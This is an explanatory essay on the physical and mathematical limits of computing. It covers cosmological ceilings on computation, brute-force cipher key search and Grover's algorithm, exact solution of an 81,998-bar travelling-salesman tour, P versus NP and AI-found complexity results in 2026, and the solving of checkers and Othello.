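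A quantity proportional to t³ grows at a relative rate of 3/t, which is 30 percent a year after ten years, 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a millennium. An exponential's relative growth rate stays constant, so even a slow exponential eventually outgrows the cube. Light-speed expansion could keep up with fivefold yearly growth for less than two years, with doubling every two years for less than nine, and with growth of 1 percent a year for about three centuries.

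The density of nearby stars, about four per thousand cubic light years, gives a rough estimate of when growth in computing would exhaust the stars within reach. Suppose that machines set out at the speed of light in 2025, that every star is as heavy as the Sun, and that each becomes a computer at the Margolus-Levitin limit as soon as the machines arrive. After 94 years they would have reached about 14,000 stars, and a training run on the fivefold trend would need all of them for a year. With doubling every two years, this would happen after about 450 years. Both estimates are extremely generous, since they leave no time to build anything or to send the results home.

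Over billions of years, even cubic growth is too optimistic, because the expansion of the universe thins out matter. Lloyd's total therefore grows only as t². If Krauss and Starkman are right about dark energy, the amount of matter within reach also has a fixed maximum.

### Reversible computers and the temperature of space

Krauss and Starkman's figure is a limit on erasures, and a reversible computer can perform many operations between erasures. At the Margolus-Levitin rate, 3.5 × 10^67 joules would support 2 × 10^101 operations per second. A reversible computer with that much energy would pass 10^120 operations in about 150 billion years and could continue computing after that.

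The computer could not avoid erasure altogether, because heat and quantum effects occasionally flip a stored bit and it has to erase the errors it finds. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) points out that the horizon's temperature sets a minimum energy for each erasure, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of corrections. But errors could be very rare. If a computer erased one bit for every 10^15 operations, the energy Krauss and Starkman calculated would last for about 10^135 operations. Growth in computing would use up that extra capacity in 21 years at a fivefold increase each year, or in a century at a doubling every two years.

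The temperature at which a civilization uses its energy appears to matter far more. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and at that temperature the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation would be enough to erase only about 10^90 bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that space will take 1.4 trillion years to cool to the temperature of the horizon, and that each joule will then allow 10^30 times as much computing. They suggest that astronomers may see no aliens because advanced civilizations are aestivating, the summer equivalent of hibernating, until the universe is cold enough.

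Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument that a civilization could compute more by waiting for the universe to cool. In their view, erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space.

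Suppose an ideal heat engine runs between two bodies at different temperatures. Heat flowing from the hot body to the cold one drives a machine that erases a computer's memory and moves the entropy into the cold body. This can continue until both bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased is the total rise in the bodies' entropy divided by k ln 2, which does not depend on the temperature of space. Waiting for space to cool therefore has no benefit while a civilization still has hot stars and cold planets to use. It helps only after the civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to a single temperature.

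The objection is convincing within its scope, and it also weakens Krauss and Starkman's number. Dividing total energy by the energy needed to erase a bit at the horizon's temperature assumes that a civilization dumps all its entropy into space at the end of time. Bennett and colleagues do not calculate a replacement, which would require adding up the spare entropy of all the matter within reach. They also doubt that a real universe would allow the full gain from waiting, since thinner radiation carries heat away more slowly and no insulation is perfect.

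They add that reversible computers, such as the adiabatic chips, save energy only by running slowly, so they do not help computing power keep doubling.

### Computing fast on little energy

The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how quickly a system can pass through fully distinguishable states. Lloyd's limits also depend on the assumption that each operation takes the computer to a new, fully distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows theoretically that a quantum computer can work without meeting this condition.

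Jordan's computer contains a clock, a set of quantum bits that record which step the calculation has reached. Normally the clock would be at one step at a time, but Jordan spreads it into a broad wave covering about as many steps as the whole calculation contains. He adds idle steps before and after the calculation, so the wave starts entirely in the first idle set and ends mostly in the second. As the wave moves, it overlaps heavily with its own position a moment earlier. The computer therefore passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many steps the calculation has.

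The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the steps still happen in the right order. In Jordan's worked example, a measurement at the end finds the finished calculation at least 88 percent of the time. The ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to the number of steps, so energy alone sets no upper limit on it. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats his conclusion that a realistic limit needs further assumptions about how densely computers can store information and how fast they can transmit it.

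Jordan still thinks the universe probably does not allow unlimited computing speed. Two quantum bits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them, and there may be a limit to how tightly they can be packed. In ordinary matter, atoms are about 2 × 10^-10 metres apart, and light crosses that distance in 7 × 10^-19 seconds. If each of the 10^25 atoms in a kilogram holds one bit, the kilogram can perform at most about 10^43 operations per second, regardless of its energy. That is only a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. A limit on the strength of the forces between the parts might also restore a speed limit. Nobody knows whether Jordan's scheme could work despite noise and imperfect parts.

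Lloyd's figures of 5.4 × 10^50 and 10^120 are therefore less certain than the theorem they are based on. The argument from cubic growth is more secure because it assumes only that there is a maximum amount of computation per kilogram and that nothing travels faster than light.

### Whether dark energy is constant

Krauss and Starkman's calculation depends on how dark energy will behave. Cosmologists describe this with w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, and w is −1 if the density never changes. If w were permanently below −1, the acceleration of the universe's expansion would increase and the limits on computing would be much tighter. The horizon would also grow warmer with time, so it would be better to compute early, close to where the matter is. For w = −1.2, Krauss and Starkman find that computing this way could outperform a central computer by a factor of up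 to 10^10.

In March 2025, however, the team behind DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps tens of millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. *Gravitational-Susceptibility Dip Behind DESI's results* (2026) reports that the DESI data, combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (the radiation left over from the early universe), disagreed with a constant dark energy density at 3.1 sigma. If the density is constant, chance would produce a disagreement this large about once in 500 tries. The paper gives a range of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma when exploding stars are added as distance markers, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery.

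The evidence for changing dark energy has weakened somewhat since then. In *DESI DR2 Results IV* (summer 2026), Adame, Aguilar and colleagues added measurements from distant hydrogen clouds and found 2.7 sigma without data from exploding stars and 3.2 sigma with it. Researchers at the South Pole Telescope report in *SPT-3G D1* (2026) that two of the three catalogues of exploding stars now give less than 3 sigma. The evidence may also depend on how much of the background radiation scattered off electrons on its way to us. According to *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026), it disappears if more of the radiation scattered than cosmologists usually assume.

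Experts disagree about the DESI result. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh as "very convinced", while George Efstathiou of Cambridge is confident that the team has misinterpreted its data. The Euclid space telescope should provide an independent check. Its first large catalogue came out in November 2026, but Aussel (2026), in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*, does not expect the data needed for cosmology until June 2027.

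The DESI result does not point to Krauss and Starkman's tighter limit. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) explains that in the best-fitting curves, w was below −1 only in the past and is above −1 today. If dark energy kept fading until the acceleration stopped, more distant matter could come within reach and the horizon would no longer set a minimum temperature, so the figure of 1.35 × 10^120 would not apply. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the expansion would reverse and the universe collapse, which would end all computing.

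The uncertainty in this limit matters little when extrapolating growth. Raising the limit by a factor of 10^30 would allow only 43 more years of fivefold annual growth, or two more centuries of doubling every two years.

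## A secret key and a shortest route: two huge searches compared

The limits on energy and matter affect a task only if it needs more operations than they allow, and that depends on the best known method for doing it. Guessing a cipher key and finding the shortest delivery route both involve searching a huge number of candidates, and the route search has far more of them. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest route through about 82,000 places, while nobody knows a practical way to find a well-chosen key.

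### Guessing a cipher key

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, a string of random bits. An attacker who knows part of the message can test a key by unscrambling the text with it and checking whether the known part comes out right. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values, and a 256-bit key has 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77.

Suppose that all the world's computers ran at *GATE*'s ceiling of 2 × 10^38 operations a year and that each trial took one operation. Trying every key would then take

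3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 2 × 10^38 = 1.7 years for 128 bits, and

1.2 × 10^77 ÷ 2 × 10^38 = 6 × 10^38 years for 256 bits.

On average the right key turns up halfway through.

A real trial takes many more than one operation. With a 128-bit key, AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind, scrambles each block of text in ten rounds. Each round replaces 16 bytes with others from a table and then mixes them. Even if each replacement took one operation and the mixing took none, a trial would need 160 operations, and the 1.7 years would become about 270 years. At one operation per trial, the computation used to train Grok 4 would have tested only about one in every 700 billion possible 128-bit keys.

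If computing power grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's training run, it would reach 2^256 operations, one for each possible 256-bit key, in 72 years, or around 2097. But growth at that rate would reach the planet's ceiling in 2042. Even a computer that erased only one bit per trial, at the Landauer limit and room temperature, would need the Sun's whole output for about 3 × 10^22 years to try every key.

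### What a quantum computer would change

An ordinary computer with no information about the key must test about half of the N possible keys on average. A quantum computer can find the key in about (π/4)√N tests using a method Lov Grover published in 1996.

The computer starts with a blend of all N keys, in which each key has a number called its amplitude. The square of the amplitude is the probability that a measurement will give that key. At first every amplitude is 1/√N, so measuring would amount to a random guess. Each step of Grover's method then changes the amplitudes in two ways:

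1. The computer runs the test on the whole blend, which flips the sign of the right key's amplitude.
2. It replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.

With four keys, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The first operation changes the right key's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The second operation raises the right key's amplitude to 1 and lowers the other three to 0, so after a single test, a measurement is certain to give the right key.

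With a larger number of keys, N, each early step adds about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude. After k of these steps, its probability is therefore about 4k²/N, compared with a k/N chance of success from k ordinary tests. The amplitude peaks after about (π/4)√N steps, and further steps reduce it.

No quantum method can do better if it can only test candidates. According to *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*, Charles Bennett and colleagues had proved before Grover published his algorithm that any such method needs on the order of √N tests. A test affects the computer's state only through the amplitude on the right key. The squares of all N amplitudes add up to 1, so that amplitude is typically no more than about 1/√N. Each test therefore changes the state by roughly that amount, and it takes about √N tests before the state depends much on which key is right.

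This argument did not rule out a method faster by a constant factor. Zalka did so in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proving that for any number of tests up to (π/4)√N, Grover's method gives the highest possible chance of success. Dohotaru (2008) gave a second proof in *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem*.

Grover's method would need 1.4 × 10^19 sequential steps for a 128-bit key and 2.7 × 10^38 for a 256-bit key. Zalka showed that there is no better way to use several quantum computers than to divide the keys between them and run separate searches, so S computers running T steps each can cover only about S × T² keys. Finishing ten times sooner therefore takes a hundred times as many computers.

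Suppose a quantum computer could perform a billion steps per second, which is very generous because each step involves running the whole cipher. It would need about 460 years to find a 128-bit key. Finding the key within a year would require 460², or about 210,000, such computers. Finding a 256-bit key within a year would require about 7 × 10^43.

Zalka's proof does not apply to a cipher with a usable pattern, because an attacker could do more than test keys one by one. Nobody has proved that AES has no such pattern. Basu and Sabin wrote in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (28 November 2026) that AI had yet to publicly break a widely used modern cipher. They also quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major discoveries in cryptography.

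### The shortest walk through 81,998 bars

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip that visits every place on a list. With n places there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours, since the starting point makes no difference and each loop can run in either direction. (The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one.)

A team led by William Cook of the University of Waterloo found the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea between December 2024 and March 2025. *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at about 2 × 10^367,308. A cipher key would need about 1.2 million bits to have as many possible values.

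The team used a table of walking times for all 3.4 billion pairs of bars. The best tour takes 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds, and they proved that no other order would save a single second. This is the largest such problem on a road map that anyone has solved exactly. The previous record was a 2021 tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments. A circuit-layout problem that Cook and others solved in 2006 was slightly larger, with 85,900 points.

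The Waterloo page quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would take 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right if the laptop lists every possible route, because there are 2.6 × 10^19 of them and listing a billion per second would take about 800 years.

The Held-Karp algorithm, published in 1962, needs only a few seconds. It relies on the fact that the best way to continue a trip depends on where the traveller is and which cities remain, but not on the order of the earlier stops. So for each set of visited cities and each final stop, the computer keeps only the shortest path. This takes about n² × 2^n operations for n cities, or about two billion for 22 cities.

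The Held-Karp algorithm's running time is still exponential, so each doubling of computer speed adds only about one place. Lloyd estimates that the observable universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations so far. With that many, a computer could list every tour of 81 places, at one operation per tour, or run Held-Karp for about 380 places. Cook's team handled 81,998 places with a method that has no such guarantee on its running time but usually works far better.

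### Ruling out tours without listing them

The team's method combines a heuristic that finds a very good tour with a proof that no tour can be shorter than a certain length. If the tour is exactly that length, it is the shortest possible.

The proof relies on linear programming, a technique for minimizing a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The program assigns each road a fraction between 0 and 1, whereas a real tour has 1 for each road it uses and 0 for the rest. Cook compares this to sending half a salesman down each branch of a fork. The fractions for the roads at each place must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. The program minimizes the total length of the roads, each multiplied by its fraction. Every real tour meets these conditions, so the minimum cannot be longer than the shortest tour.

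At first this lower limit may be much too low. For example, six places might form two clusters of three, with a distance of 1 between places in the same cluster and 10 between places in different clusters. The program's best answer is then two separate triangles with a total length of 6, which is not a tour.

The remedy is to add a condition that every tour meets but the false answer does not. Any tour must cross between the clusters at least twice, so the fractions of the crossing roads must add up to at least 2. Mathematicians call such a condition a cutting plane because it cuts off some of the allowed answers. All the fractions add up to 6, so the total length is now at least 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24. A tour of length 24 is easy to find, so one added condition is enough to prove it the best of the 60 tours without checking the others.

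Larger problems need many such conditions, and the program may still give some roads fractions such as one half. The computer then uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into two cases, one where the tour must use a certain road and one where it must not. It calculates a lower limit on the tour length in each case. If that limit is at least as long as the best tour found so far, no tour in that case can be shorter than the best one, so the computer discards the case. About one tour in 41,000 through the Korean bars uses any given road, so discarding the case that requires it would eliminate more than 10^367,303 tours.

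Proving that a tour is the shortest usually takes much longer than finding it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers solved the problem for 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun, who was also on the Korean team, found a tour 855,597 units long. By June the researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within a hundredth of one percent of the best. A delivery company would have had no reason to wait for the proof that it was the best, which came in May 2004. The whole computation took the equivalent of 85 years on one computer. A later tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of computer time, according to the University of Waterloo.

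### Why the larger search is easier

| Search | Candidates | Best known method |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key | 3 × 10^38 | trying nearly all the keys, or about 10^19 steps on a quantum computer |
| 256-bit key | 10^77 | trying nearly all the keys, or about 3 × 10^38 steps on a quantum computer |
| Shortest tour of 81,998 bars | 2 × 10^367,308 | cutting planes and branch-and-bound, over four months |
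| Cheapest network joining the same bars | about 10^402,900 | sorting the 3.4 billion distances |

The last search in the table has by far the most candidates but is the easiest. Suppose a planner wants to connect all the bars with as little cable as possible. The planner sorts the distances between bars and, starting with the shortest, adds each link that joins two parts of the network not yet connected and skips the rest. This always gives the network with the least cable and takes a few minutes of computing.

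The shortest tour is harder to find because adding the shortest links first can force very long ones later. But the distances still provide a lot of information. Changing a few stops in a good tour usually gives another fairly good one, so a heuristic can improve a tour step by step. A single lower limit on length can also rule out a huge group of tours.

Cipher designers try to remove any information that would help an attacker narrow the search. If an attacker tries a key with 127 of its 128 bits right, a good cipher produces text that looks as random as the text from any other wrong key. The attacker cannot tell that the guess was close, and has no equivalent of the lower limit on route length that can rule out many routes at once.

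### P, NP and NP-hard

Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a tour shorter than 1,000 kilometres exists is in NP, since anyone can check a proposed tour by adding up its distances.

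A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour, is NP-hard. So if P and NP are different classes, no method can solve every case of it exactly in polynomial time.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody had published a proof by early December 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three results, from 1975, 1994 and 2008, showing that broad families of arguments cannot settle the question. It adds that the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June that he saw no workable line of attack. He advised people to start by trying to prove that SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, has no method whose running time grows only as n², but predicted that this would fail too.

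The outlook has changed since then. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 percent. The next day he wrote that he felt a proof was not far off.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would have limited practical implications, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some inputs to an NP-hard problem, but those inputs may be rare or artificial. Mathematicians solved the Korean tour, an instance of an NP-hard problem, in months. Because users pick their keys at random, a cipher's designers have to make nearly every key hard to find, which P ≠ NP would not guarantee.

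A proof that P = NP might also have little practical effect. A method that takes n^100 steps on an input of n bits runs in polynomial time but is useless even when n is ten. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

### Limits that AI proved or removed in 2026

People who cannot get the best answer can often settle for a good one. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many problems there is also a limit to how good an answer can be found quickly. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes a network whose points each need a colour. Every link has a rule that determines the colour of one end from the colour of the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, the problem is easy, because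 choosing a colour for one point determines its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours', and so on. It is enough to try each colour once at the starting point. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard if even a tiny share of the rules conflict. With enough colours, no fast method could then tell a network where 99 percent of the rules can hold from one where only 1 percent can.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, as Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Suppose the task is to divide people into two groups so that as many feuding pairs as possible are separated. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average, and a method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number. The proof implies that guaranteeing even 88 percent is NP-hard. It also implies that, for a whole family of problems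 in which the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, the standard method gives the best guarantee of any fast method, unless P = NP. These too are worst-case results, and a heuristic may do much better on the cases people meet in practice.

Later that month, AI disproved a limit that most experts had believed in. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of n yes-or-no values meets every condition on a list. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve it must grow exponentially with n, even if each condition involves only three values. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and Anthropic also announced a disproof. For problems of this kind, then,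 doubling the speed is not mathematically limited to adding a fixed amount to the solvable size.

It remains true in practice, at least with OpenAI's method. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method's best version still tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 (about 10^39,456) variables and conditions. By Lloyd's most generous estimate, the observable universe can store 10^120 bits, so no computer could hold a problem large enough for the method to help.

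On 24 November OpenAI released two results on linear programming, the technique behind the Korean tour. Existing methods already ran in polynomial time, but their number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the numbers had. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls removing this dependence one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning its number of steps depends only on the number of variables and conditions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, also lists a polynomial-time method for finding the best strategy in certain two-player games that involve chance.

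OpenAI's other result, an AI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, established a new limit on the traditional simplex method for solving linear programs. The conditions of a linear program define a many-sided solid, and the simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. The conjecture held that some path along the edges between any two corners is always fairly short. Its disproof means that no version of the simplex method that keeps to the corners can run in polynomial time in every case. Earlier in the year, *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) had proved that a short route always exists if it may also cut through the interior.

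Huiberts expects the disproof to have little practical effect. The smallest solid in its construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real programs also shift the conditions slightly, and her recent work proves that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

Mathematicians have proved few limits that don't depend on P ≠ NP or a similar assumption, so the evidence that most seemingly hard problems are hard consists mainly of failed attempts to find fast methods. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes one proven limit, which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices. By their analysis, the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates must grow slightly faster than the length of the list. Previous results for general circuits on comparable problems had shown only that the number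 of gates grows at least in proportion to the length.

### Problems that no computer can solve

Some problems cannot be solved by any method, however long a computer runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. If H predicts that it stops, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong. The argument holds for any speed and any amount of memory, so more computing cannot help. Such problems, called undecidable, are the clearest exception to the idea that enough computing can do anything. But Turing's proof rules out only a single method that works for every program.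 Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and nothing suggests that people can solve the general problem either.

### Better algorithms and faster chips

Better algorithms have often sped up computation as much as better hardware has. In 2010 the US president's science advisers cited a production-planning problem in linear programming that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. They attributed this 43-million-fold speedup to faster processors, which contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms, which contributed a factor of about 43,000.

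*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared twenty-year-old SAT programs running on new computers with new SAT programs running on twenty-year-old computers. The new programs on the old computers did at least as well, so two decades of better algorithms had helped at least as much as two decades of better chips. This progress was in typical cases, since the Exponential Time Hypothesis had not been disproved.

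Linear programming and SAT may be unusually favourable examples, because researchers have worked on them intensively. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all since their invention. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 percent had improved at least as fast as hardware, and 14 percent had improved so much that people could use them in new ways.

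A better algorithm usually changes how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, so it saves more on larger problems. Replacing a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n × log2(n) saves a factor of 100 when n is a thousand, and 50,000 when n is a million. Such gains end once the number of steps is close to the length of the input, since a computer has to read its input at least once. The cheapest-network problem reached that point in November 2026, when Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method, found mostly by AI, whose running time is proportional to the number of links. Aaronson calls finding such a method a huge open problem, but the previous best method was already so close to the limit that the improvement is less than fivefold for any network that fits in a computer.

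Exponential problems have more room for improvement. A new method that cuts the work from 2^n steps to 2^(n/2) doubles the largest n a computer can handle, whereas doubling the computer's speed adds only one to n. The travelling salesman problem shows how large this difference can become. In 1954 George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved it by hand for 49 American cities, using an early form of the cutting-plane method. If each added city had doubled the work, computing power that doubled every two years would have raised the record to about 84 cities after 71 years.

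## Checkers, Othello and chess: which games can be solved

Solving a game means proving how it ends if neither player makes a mistake, so a winning plan has to work against every possible reply by the opponent. Computers have solved checkers and Othello, in both cases after examining a tiny fraction of the positions. Nobody has solved chess, although programs have beaten the best human players for almost thirty years.

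### Three grades of solution

Researchers distinguish three grades of solution, a classification they usually credit to Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*.

| Grade | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | the result under perfect play | Hex on large boards, a win for the first player |
| Weak | the result, and a strategy that achieves it from the start | checkers |
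| Strong | perfect play from every position that can arise | Connect Four |

An ultra-weak solution may need no computing. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) used logic alone to show that White can at least draw in a version of chess where players may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either. The argument does not show which moves White should play.

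A weak solution guarantees only the result of perfect play, so if the opponent blunders, the program may miss the win and settle for a draw. A strong solution would find the win, but it must cover far more positions. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, counted these positions for Othello on a 6×6 board. Among those with 19 discs, a weak solution needed about 90,000 and a strong one would need 5 billion. He proposes an intermediate kind of solution, which covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, and it needed 2.4 million.

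Strong solutions therefore exist mainly for small games. Connect Four has 4.5 trillion positions, and researchers proved in 1988 that the first player can force a win, according to Discover Magazine's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello*. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) gives the result for every position. Young (2025), in *Collapsi is strongly solved*, strongly solved a new game that starts from a random deal of cards, in which the first player can force a win in 77.7 percent of deals. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) covers a smaller version of a one-player puzzle, and *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) adds results for small Go boards.

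### Positions and sequences of moves

The game tree contains every possible sequence of moves. It is usually much larger than the set of positions, because different sequences can lead to the same position. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, so there are 7^6 = 117,649 ways to play the first six moves, but these lead to only 16,422 positions. Othello has about 10^28 positions and 10^58 possible games.

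Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a program can store the value of each position it has finished searching and look it up when the position comes up again. This saves time but uses memory, and for large games the memory runs out.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax is the basic rule for working out the value of a position. The example below is adapted from one of Shannon's. White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the numbers are scores for the resulting positions from White's point of view.

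| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +3 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +5 | −6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each move is worth the minimum of its row. White then chooses the move with the highest value, which is A. In a longer game, the program starts from the final positions and works back, alternating between minimums and maximums.

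Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. The program first examines all three replies to A and finds that White can get at least +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so B is worth at most −7. White will not choose B, so the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C rules out that move in the same way, so the program examines five positions instead of nine.

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it tries B, then C, then A, each move turns out better than the last, so it has to examine all nine positions.

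With b choices at each turn and d turns, the tree has b^d final positions. To prove that White can get at least +1, the program must examine only one move at each of White's turns, but every reply at each of Black's. Only half the turns therefore multiply the number of positions by b, so the proof needs b^(d/2) final positions. A second proof, that White can get no more than +1, needs one reply for Black and every move for White. When d is even, the two proofs together need 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions, because they share one line of play. That is 5 in the example, and in a long game it is about twice the square root of the number of final positions in the whole tree.

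To get the full saving, the program would have to try the best move first every time, which requires knowing the answer in advance. Real programs use heuristics to guess the best move. Even with perfect guesses, the work grows exponentially with the number of moves searched ahead, but the program can search about twice as many moves ahead with the same amount of computing.

### Checkers from both ends

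Checkers has 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Their project began in 1989.

The team that solved checkers worked backwards from the end of the game and forwards from the start. They began the backward part with every position that has a single piece on the board, where the side with the piece has won. They then worked through all positions with two pieces, then three, and so on. Every capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result is already in the database. The finished database gives the result for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. It fits into 237 gigabytes because the team compressed 154 positions into each byte.

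Better hardware made this possible, but each extra piece required a lot of it. Building the databases for up to eight pieces took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, and the team then stopped because the rest was too hard. When it restarted in 2001, newer computers repeated the work in a month, about 84 times as fast. Going from eight pieces to ten multiplies the number of positions by 88, so the speedup was enough to add about two pieces.

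The forward part searched from the opening until each line of play reached the database. Checkers players must capture when they can, so pieces disappear quickly. A managing program selected the positions to examine, and about 50 computers evaluated them. At first the manager treated any position with a large estimated advantage as a win. Once this produced a complete outline of a proof, the manager raised the threshold and filled in the gaps, until the proof used only proven results.

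Tournament checkers has about 300 possible three-move openings, but the proof required solving only 19. The rest were duplicates, or alpha-beta pruning showed that they could not affect the result. The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions. The search and the database together covered about one in 3.6 million of all the positions in checkers.

Neither a database nor a search alone would have been enough to solve checkers. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that a database of every position would take about 10^18 bytes, even with excellent compression. A pure alpha-beta search would have to examine about 10^21 positions, even under assumptions they call unreasonably optimistic.

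### Othello and the dispute about its proof

In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any line of enemy discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) weakly solved the game, proving that it too is a draw with perfect play, as strong players had long expected.

Takizawa split the game into three stages:

1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations once, and had a strong Othello program called Edax estimate each result. He then picked 2,587 positions whose results, if the estimates were right, would prove the draw.
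2. From each of these he searched fourteen moves further, again using estimates to decide which positions the proof needed. Whenever an estimate turned out wrong, he corrected it and searched again.
3. Edax solved the resulting 1.5 billion positions exactly, each with 36 empty squares left.

In total, Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or about one for every 6.6 billion that exist. At the speed Takizawa reports, the search would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years. He ran the search on his employer's supercomputer.

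The proof drew questions within weeks. Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that nobody had yet verified it independently. Takizawa had modified Edax for the proof. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a thread on a chess programming forum, John Kominek asked whether the modified search might overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, inspected the code and approved it. The change affects only the shallow preliminary searches that help Edax order moves well. The final search still runs to the end of the game, without the shortcuts that could miss something.

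Takizawa says his result only just meets the standard for a weak solution. His program looks up its moves in a table until 36 squares are empty and then calculates the rest, which takes a lot of computing for some positions. He thinks a hardware error is very unlikely to have changed the result, because most of the machines used error-correcting memory. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* lists Othello among the weakly solved games.

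### Shannon's estimate for chess

Shannon estimated that a chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side therefore gives about 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (His own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years.)

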